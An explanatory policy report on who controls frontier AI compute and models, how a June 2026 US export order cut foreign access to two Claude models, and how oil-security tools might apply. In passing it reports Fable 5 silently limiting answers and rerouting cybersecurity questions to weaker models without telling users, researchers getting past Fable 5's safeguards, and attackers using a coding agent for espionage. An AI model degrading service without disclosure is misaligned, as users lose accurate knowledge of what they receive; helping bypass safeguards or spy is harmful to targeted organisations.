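# Who controls frontier AI, and how governments secure access to it in a crisis

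## What access to frontier AI means and how it can be lost

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Nearly everyone who uses one does so over the internet, through a service that another organisation runs, often in another country. On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring foreign nationals from two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of arrival as 5:21pm Eastern time. The company could not immediately check customers' nationality, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

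The letter imposed an export control, a legal requirement to hold a government licence before giving goods, software or technology to foreigners. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the countries whose firms make frontier models "producer states" (in practice, the United States and China) and all other countries "dependent states". A ministry or bank in a dependent state may pay for a frontier model for years without ever holding a copy. It has permission to send requests to the model, and several companies and at least one foreign government can withdraw that permission.

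### The path of a request

Suppose a European ministry sorts its incoming letters with a Claude model that it buys through Microsoft Foundry, the AI marketplace on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The ministry's own software sends each letter, with an instruction, to an address that Microsoft runs. Microsoft checks the ministry's login and permissions and adds the charge to its Azure bill. The message then goes to a data centre where Nvidia chips run the model and produce the answer. Microsoft provides the building and the machines, but control at this step passes to Anthropic, which operates the model, processes the data and is responsible for the quality of the service. Anthropic also sets the filters that determine which requests the model will answer.

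The ministry controls only the first of these steps, and it may not know where the last one happens. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (July 2026) described a Foundry deployment that had an address in Sweden but whose terms let Microsoft run the computing anywhere, including in the United States. Azure then had no European processing zone for Claude, and one practitioner reported that a large Dutch bank had forbidden the service for that reason.

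Amazon's cloud company, AWS, divides the work differently on its Bedrock service. It copies the developer's model into accounts that AWS owns, one for each developer in each region. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer has no access to those accounts. Customers still lost access on 12 June, after Anthropic asked AWS to revoke both models for all users in all regions, as Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* records. Vercel, which resells many developers' models through one gateway, also cut off its users, and its *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told them that the company did not know if or when the model would return. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply lay with the model's supplier, so customers of the big cloud platforms lost the model at the same time. Buying the same model through a second cloud therefore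 helps if there is a problem at the first cloud, but not if the problem is at the developer.

### Weights, training and inference

Those servers mostly hold a very large file of numbers. A model consists of many simple processing units with connections between them, and each number, or weight, sets the strength of one connection. Training finds good values for the weights by adjusting them over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the running of the finished model each time someone uses it. Both training and inference need compute, meaning the chips and the power to run them.

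If a country loses its compute for inference, software that depends on AI stops working immediately. Losing compute for training hurts in a year or two, because the country cannot build its next model. Newer models also work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, which Bengio and colleagues note takes more compute for inference.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Developers of closed models, such as Claude, therefore keep the weights private or share them only with cloud partners, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to those companies. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer releases the complete weights, a full description of the model's design, and enough code to run it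 on any input.

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or its developer's government later decides, so most fallback plans include open-weight models. Running one still requires enough hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of any single AI chip, so a ministry that wants to run the model needs a cluster of expensive machines and people who can operate them. The term "sovereign AI" refers to government-backed efforts to gain national control over compute, models, data or operation.

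### Four kinds of access

Officials and companies use "access" for different arrangements. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that inspect a model, independent evaluators who test it, and security defenders who use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Ordinary customers, who buy the service, are a fourth group and by far the largest.

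Governments inspect models to learn what they can do, ideally before release. Either law or an agreement with the developer sets the terms. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office published powers to demand documents and evaluate models. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary preview for "covered" frontier models, which are those that cross a classified threshold. RUSI objects less to the inspection than to outsiders being unable to see the criteria.

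*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that independent evaluators depend mostly on the developer's goodwill for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Most evaluators get black-box access, and only for a short time. For example, Apollo Research, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for developers asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

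Security defenders need a model that will answer requests developers normally block. According to AWS (2026), Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the filters that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. Trusted partners are organisations that may use a model before the general public can, or when the public cannot use it at all. The developer chooses them, but since June 2026 it has not always made the final decision. When Mythos 5 first became available again, it went to a set of US organisations that the US government had approved on 26 June. Four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still negotiating with the government over the other partners, domestic and foreign.

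Customers pay and accept the company's terms, which can be intrusive. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to look for misuse, and AWS tells its users that some model developers on Bedrock make human review of inputs and outputs a condition of use.

One kind of access does not guarantee another. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not secure access for British customers on 12 June.

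### Six ways to lose it

Interruptions differ in how much warning they give, who can end them, and whether a customer can escape by going to another supplier.

| Cause | Warning | Who can reverse it | Does switching supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order by the producer state | Hours, or none | The government that gave the order, perhaps its courts | Only if the order leaves the new supplier alone; a different cloud with the same model is no use |
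| Refusal or rule by the company | From none to six months or more | The company | Usually, unless rivals have the same rule |
| Ban by the buyer's own government | Some, as a public dispute tends to come first | That government or its courts | Yes |
| Shortage of compute | Weeks or months of queues and caps | Cloud firms and developers, slowly | A little, since suppliers compete for the same chips |
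| Damage or power loss at a data centre | None | The operator and the power company | Yes, and so does another region of the same supplier |
| Financial failure of the supplier | Probably months | Investors, a buyer or a state | Yes, unless several fail together |

An order by the producer state is the hardest cause of lost access to plan around, because the supplier cannot reverse it. A company can offer an access guarantee, a promise that a user will keep a model under stated conditions, but it cannot promise to disobey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in June mostly had no contractual remedy either. Switching models did work then, because the letter covered only two models, and Anthropic's others stayed available, as did its competitors'. But customers may not be able to rely on switching, because moving from one American developer to another leaves them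 under the same government. DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Companies also limit or cut off access, sometimes without telling users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised on 11 June, a day before the government's letter, because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy the model. Users had also complained that the model passed their cybersecurity questions to weaker ones. Planned retirement gives customers more warning. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* rules out an end of service before 9 June 2027 and allows for a wind-down of at least six months. These dates describe the company's intentions, however, and in this case the government overrode them on the third day. *Project Greenhouse* (2026),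 a paper on building fully open models, notes that customers also cannot control changes in price and permitted uses. For a public body on a fixed budget, a steep price rise may end access as surely as a ban.

A government can also lose access through a dispute with a domestic supplier. After Anthropic quarrelled with the US Department of Defense over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Such a ban applies to one supplier, so the agencies it covers can switch to a competitor, provided they have not built their systems around that supplier's model.

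Access can also be lost through shortage, which is slower and easier to mistake for bad service. InfoQ quotes online comments from two practitioners who complained that Claude was officially available on Azure, but they had to request capacity through a form and hope for approval. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory across the industry, so a second supplier may have no more capacity than the first. The risk is greatest for governments that expect to need far more inference in an emergency than on a normal day, because they will be requesting it when others are too.

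Physical loss is the most familiar of the six, and cloud companies have long planned for it. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, too much to relocate when the grid fails, so the work has to move to another site. This can conflict with keeping data in one country. Microsoft's routing can send a European request to any region, which a data-protection officer would consider a defect but which keeps the service running if one site burns down. A ministry that insists on processing within one country loses some of that protection unless the supplier has spare machines at a second site there.

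Bankruptcy is the least tested way to lose access. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They think another company would probably buy a failing developer, and its models would survive with different costs and a different pace of development. That seems right for any single failure, but a general loss of confidence in AI companies would be worse because it could weaken the alternatives at the same time.

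### What counts as a crisis

The emergencies that matter most for access are war, a major cyberattack, a diplomatic rupture, and the discovery that a model can do something dangerous. They tend to cause several of the six failures at once. War can destroy data centres and give the producer state a reason to keep its compute for itself. During a major cyberattack, every defender turns to the same few suppliers in the same week. The attackers may keep their own tools throughout, because open-weight models stay in circulation and criminals can rent closed ones through ordinary accounts. In a diplomatic rupture, the producer state can restore service to only some countries and ask for concessions in return.

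Unlike the other causes of lost access, the discovery of a dangerous capability may come without any warning to a dependent state. The letter of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found in its own tests that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so a government's belief in a danger can be enough to cut off access, whether or not the danger is new. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern, and foreign governments whose offices used the model had even less information.

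## How concentrated control is, from chips to models

The order of 12 June reached every user of two models because one company in one country made them. Whether a government could do the same to frontier AI as a whole depends on how few companies and countries control what a model needs: chips, data centres to house them, developers to train the model and clouds to sell it. Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the public estimates, warns that real performance also depends on the work a chip is doing.

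### Chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon design their own, AMD has a smaller share, and Huawei supplies China. The American designers don't manufacture their own AI chips, and they depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, for the most advanced ones. This makes TSMC a chokepoint, a supplier so hard to replace that whoever controls it can deny others an essential service. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that no country, including the United States, can control every input. Of the two producer states, China is more vulnerable to shocks in semiconductor supply, with 2.7 times the American exposure according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

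Huawei is the main alternative to American chips, but its output is small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, counting both the number of chips and the speed of each. US export rules keep Huawei short of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought it ten times the memory it can get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia, because each of its chips does less. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because demand at home exceeded supply. For now, a country that wants to avoid American chips has almost nowhere to buy others in large numbers.

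### Owners

Governments own few of these chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

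No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each maker sold, mostly from the maker's revenue, then divides Nvidia's sales among buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI checks the result against the buyers' capital spending. The analysts put Meta's share at 11%, which would have meant that Nvidia chips took up less of Meta's budget in 2025 than in 2024 despite a building boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to China.

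The largest known gap in these estimates is smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has officially sold only about 400,000 there since 2022. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share from 5% to between 7% and 13%. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

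The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

### Users and locations

The companies that train frontier models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google's and Meta's AI labs share their parent companies' chips with other divisions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges; DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

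Together the five labs used about 6.1 million chips. Their share of the world's operating chips depends on how long a chip takes to go from sale to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 16 million if it takes three months, which makes the labs' share 38%, and at 12 million if it takes six, which makes it 51%. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and social media posts, serve cloud customers or run less advanced models. These chips would be a large reserve in a shortage, but only a government with authority over their owners could redirect them.

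The shares also differ when chips are counted by location. CNAS states that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure comes from an Epoch AI dataset of large chip clusters in May 2025, which puts about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. That 15% covers only known clusters, while the 5% owned by Chinese companies is based on worldwide chip sales up to the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during that year, and China's share shrank. Foreign-owned chips in China are unlikely to explain the gap, since most of the chips there probably belong to Chinese companies.

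American companies, though, also build data centres abroad, so some are in one country and owned by a company from another. The Swedish government could protect a Microsoft data centre in Sweden or cut its power, but Washington could still order Microsoft to refuse a customer there.

Individual sites show how far apart the two producer states are. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from this worked out the electrical power and then the number of chips. They estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two other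 Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, an American lead of about two to one. In AI compute, American owners lead by about fifteen to one.

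### Developers and clouds

Companies in the United States and China have also developed nearly all top-ranked models, according to CNAS. Revenue is split less evenly between the two countries than the top-ranked models are. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Most large customers buy models through a cloud. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three biggest cloud companies overall and almost certainly the three biggest for AI. All three are among the five hyperscalers that own most of the chips, and Google also develops frontier models. Anthropic rents chips from Google, its competitor, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, another competitor. A ministry that buys Claude from Amazon and Gemini from Google is using two developers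 and two clouds, but its suppliers are not fully independent because Anthropic runs partly on Google's hardware.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. Squaring gives large shares more weight. If the five hyperscalers split their 71% of AI compute equally, at 14.2% each, they would contribute 5 × 14.2², or about 1,008 points. But Google's share is larger, and with Google at 25% and the other four at 11.5% each, the contribution is 625 + 529, or 1,154 points.

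CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, has about 4% and xAI about 3%. Adding these two, and counting the Chinese companies as one owner, brings the total to about 1,200. The remaining 17% is split among many smaller owners, so it would add little. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies generally call one between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. Ownership of AI compute is near the bottom of the moderate range.

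The index is higher if shares are added up by country before squaring. The hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave are all American and together hold 78%, which alone gives 6,084 points. If every unidentified owner were American too, the index would be about 9,050.

| What is divided | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by owning company, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four others about 11.5% each | About 1,200 |
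| AI compute by owner's country, end of 2025 | United States at least 78%, China 5% | 6,100 to 9,050 |
| Large AI clusters by location, May 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | About 5,900 |
| Data centres of all kinds by location, 2026 | United States 50%, China 22% | About 3,000 |

Merger authorities measure concentration by company because a customer who dislikes one company's price can go to another. Switching companies doesn't protect against a government order, which can bind every company in the country on the same day. For a dependent state that fears such an order, the relevant concentration score is the one by country, which is several times the score by company. Even the company score slightly understates concentration, because it treats all chips as if customers could rent them, including those of Meta, which has no cloud division.

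### What keeps control concentrated

Staying at the frontier costs several times more each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include the cost of serving customers. For training alone, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Hardware costs for the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, according to an Epoch AI summary reprinted by Human Progress, and on that trend the largest machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

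Public AI supercomputers have fallen behind private ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year, while that of public ones grew 1.9 times. At those rates, a government that matched the best private system today would have one about a sixth as powerful as the best private system in five years. The cost of entry is also higher than the price of a single training run, because most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs.

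Long contracts then take capacity off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and it agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a 30% rise in the hourly price of AI chips in the first months of 2026. In its deliberately simple projection, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Spending limits would probably slow them before that, since worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

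Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they tend to go where the compute is. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". A ministry could perhaps pay a few such salaries, but it could not easily match that compute.

AI itself now adds to the leaders' advantage. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outsiders pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. A developer can also use a model for its own research before selling it, or without ever selling it. Epoch AI's model database lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system, dated May 2026, as "unreleased". Nobody outside the companies knows how many such models exist or how much they help.

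### What spreads it

Reaching a given level of ability takes much less computation once someone else has reached it. According to the same Epoch AI database, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general capability after training that took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one eighty-sixth of that computation. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative and the error ranges of the two scores overlap, but the difference in computation would still be large if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. The hardware needed to run models of a given ability also shrinks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

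Some of the saving comes from distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. *On Kimi K3*, an assessment of Moonshot's July 2026 model, calls it "somewhat distilled" and predicts that it will do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps a follower catch up much more than overtake. It also depends on access to that model, which the leader can restrict, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's answers to suspected copiers.

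Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities, and nobody can easily reverse that. It also puts pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September scored three index points below the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so its lag behind closed models is relatively easy to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a combined index and found the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

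By coincidence, one trend line had the gap between open models and the frontier closing completely on that day. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew the line in June from a single index but warned against trusting it, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where access may matter most in an emergency. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it measured for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly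 less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Lags in months are an imperfect measure because they depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. The comparison also uses public dates, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

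The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Comparisons over several years are harder still, because tests stop being useful over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, split the years since 2022 into eras and compared models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

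The same lag in months also means a wider capability gap when models improve faster. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, with open-weight models 4.4 months behind. At that rate, closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, for example 12 hours instead of 7. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to almost 2.8. *On Kimi K3*, which puts that model at least four months behind, also argues that a month now represents more progress than it used to.

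The lag also measures only what a model can do, so it is a poor guide to how many people a country can serve with it. Chinese developers are about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but Chinese companies own a small fraction of the compute that American companies own. Chinese developers can give a foreign ministry the weights of a nearly current model, but the ministry would still have to find the chips to run it, most likely Nvidia's.

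## Why governments treat AI as a strategic resource like energy and trade

Governments have long treated oil supply as a matter of national security because armies and economies depend on it. They now have similar reasons to worry about AI. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the US military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign against about thirty organisations, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. They argue that without frontier models, a country's defenders fall behind attackers and its companies fall behind foreign competitors.

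### Power over a network

The best-known theory of how a state turns other countries' dependence into leverage is "weaponized interdependence", from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users join the service that most others already use and companies save money by routing everything through one place. Nobody designs these hubs as weapons, but a state with authority over one can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

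Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it could hardly do business abroad. The United States and its allies could therefore demand SWIFT's data and shut out a whole country's banks.

Besides having a hub on its territory, a state needs the laws and agencies to give it orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect huge amounts of data from American internet companies but had no legal means to make them cut off other countries.

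Frontier AI meets both conditions. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and export-control law gave the US government the legal means to issue its June 2026 order. The panopticon effect probably applies as well. Farrell and Newman describe the PRISM programme, under which the US government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. AI companies hold similar records, and the drafts and questions a ministry sends to a model may reveal more than its bank transfers.

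AI also fits Farrell and Newman's account less closely because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, its hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them, rather than a network. A bank that leaves SWIFT on its own loses contact with the banks that stay, whereas a ministry that stops using Claude loses some capability and has to rebuild some software but can still deal with everyone it dealt with before. Customers stay with the leaders mostly because building a rival is enormously expensive, so a leader's power over them lasts only as long as its lead.

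That lead is larger for chips than for models. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a market lead. His examples are the dollar, used in nearly 90% of foreign-exchange transactions; Nvidia, with more than 85% of the AI chip market; and China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. American models don't meet that standard as clearly. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, so the American near monopoly covers only the newest few months of progress. That lead matters a great deal in cybersecurity but much less in tasks such as sorting letters.

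Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman expected allies to pose the greatest danger to American power, because they control important hubs or could build alternatives. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs essay on the same theory, warns that the United States now faces other powers with their own chokepoints. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, lists advanced chipmaking in Taiwan among the world's chokepoints, alongside cloud platforms, data centres and the Strait of Hormuz.

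### Oil and AI compared

Farrell and Newman thought oil was a poor fit for their theory because its market has so many sellers that there is "no single point of control". AI has fewer sellers, and it differs from oil in other ways that matter for emergency planning.

| | Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer store it? | Yes | Weights yes, chip time no |
| How fast does a stock lose value? | Barely, over months | By about a third in 90 days, relative to the newest model |
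| Can a buyer change supplier? | Usually, among many countries | Easily among companies, but nearly all are in two countries |
| How quickly can supply stop? | Over days or weeks, as cargoes already at sea still arrive | Within hours |
| Who owns it? | Often states | Private companies |

The figure of a third comes from Mozilla's estimate that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model stored for three months can handle tasks 0.69 times as long as the newest model can (2^(−3/5.5)), and after a year the ratio is 0.22. The stored model will still translate a letter as well as it did when it was downloaded, but falling behind matters where an opponent has the newer model.

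An AI reserve resembles a spare power station more than a tank of oil. Running a model doesn't use up its stored weights. It uses time on chips, which can't be saved for later. A government therefore has to keep machines, electricity and staff ready, and replace the model every few months. Unlike an oil tank, those machines can do useful work until a crisis.

Ownership also affects how far a buyer can trust a promise of supply. A government buying from a state oil company deals with one decision-maker, but a government buying AI has to trust both a company and that company's government. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the company also answers to shareholders and creditors. Fried, of the Hudson Institute, describes a contest between governments and AI companies over who sets the rules for access. The US government may end up on both sides of that contest. According to RUSI, Trump has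 favoured buying shares in AI companies, as his government did when it bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

### What carries over from energy security

Oil importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the 1973 oil crisis. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports and be ready to join the others in releasing them. Each member's share of a joint release is proportional to how much oil it uses.

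The system had its largest test in March 2026, when the war in the Middle East cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than 10% of their earlier level. Offshore Technology, a trade publication, put members' stocks at about 1.8 billion barrels, a third of them held by industry under government mandate. Members agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels, and the IEA (2026) listed contributions totaling 426 million, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. The agency called the release a significant buffer but said that reopening the strait mattered more.

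Diversification applies to AI if governments count suppliers by country, not by company. Some of the IEA's less familiar tools also apply fairly well. A member may keep part of its oil stocks abroad if a treaty guarantees access in a crisis, and a small country with little spare electricity could reserve chips in a neighbour's data centre on similar terms. Members can also restrain demand, for example by limiting driving. An AI equivalent would be to suspend video generation so that hospitals and security teams have enough compute. Members can temporarily relax fuel-quality standards, much as a government might briefly waive its rules on where data must be kept. The IEA also runs emergency exercises, one part of which takes place by email to test how well members communicate and collect data. A similar exercise for the loss of a major model would cost very little.

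Sharing is the hardest part of the IEA's oil system to copy for AI. Members other than the United States supplied about 60% of the oil in March 2026. A pool of AI compute would be small without the United States, and with it the pool would depend on the government whose orders the other members fear. Oil importers also own or control their stocks, whereas developers of closed models do not give foreign governments the weights. The IEA counts on spare oil production within 30 days, but new AI data centres take far longer, so extra compute in an emergency would have to come from chips already in use for other work.

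Access to AI can also disappear faster than governments can agree to release emergency oil stocks. The IEA expects its members to need a couple of days to agree on a release, but on 12 June 2026 foreign users lost access to two AI models in one evening.

### Electricity and physical attack

AI also depends on energy directly. A cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 150 megawatts all year uses 1.3 terawatt-hours. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. If the difference were ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the cluster would cost about $131 million more to run each year in Europe. That is a handicap, but the chips cost billions of dollars. For governments planning for a crisis, the availability of electricity matters more than its price.

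The power supply for data centres may not be secure, even in the United States. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes new rules for cutting off customers at PJM, the operator of the largest US grid. PJM wants new data centres of 50 megawatts or more to lose power first in a shortage unless they bring their own generation, according to *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* (Tom's Hardware). *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows.

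The federal government has also prepared to take data centres off the grid. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October 2026 order let a power distributor direct large customers to use back-up supplies if necessary. Back-up power usually comes from diesel generators, so AI would depend on oil supplies in a long blackout.

Data centres can also endanger the grid. Their equipment switches to back-up power when the voltage dips, and if many sites switch at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs. In 2026, data centres in Virginia dropped more than 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds (Owens, 2026, *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, notes that regulators had investigated a similar case in 2024 and expects rules soon that require data centres to stay connected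 through brief disturbances.

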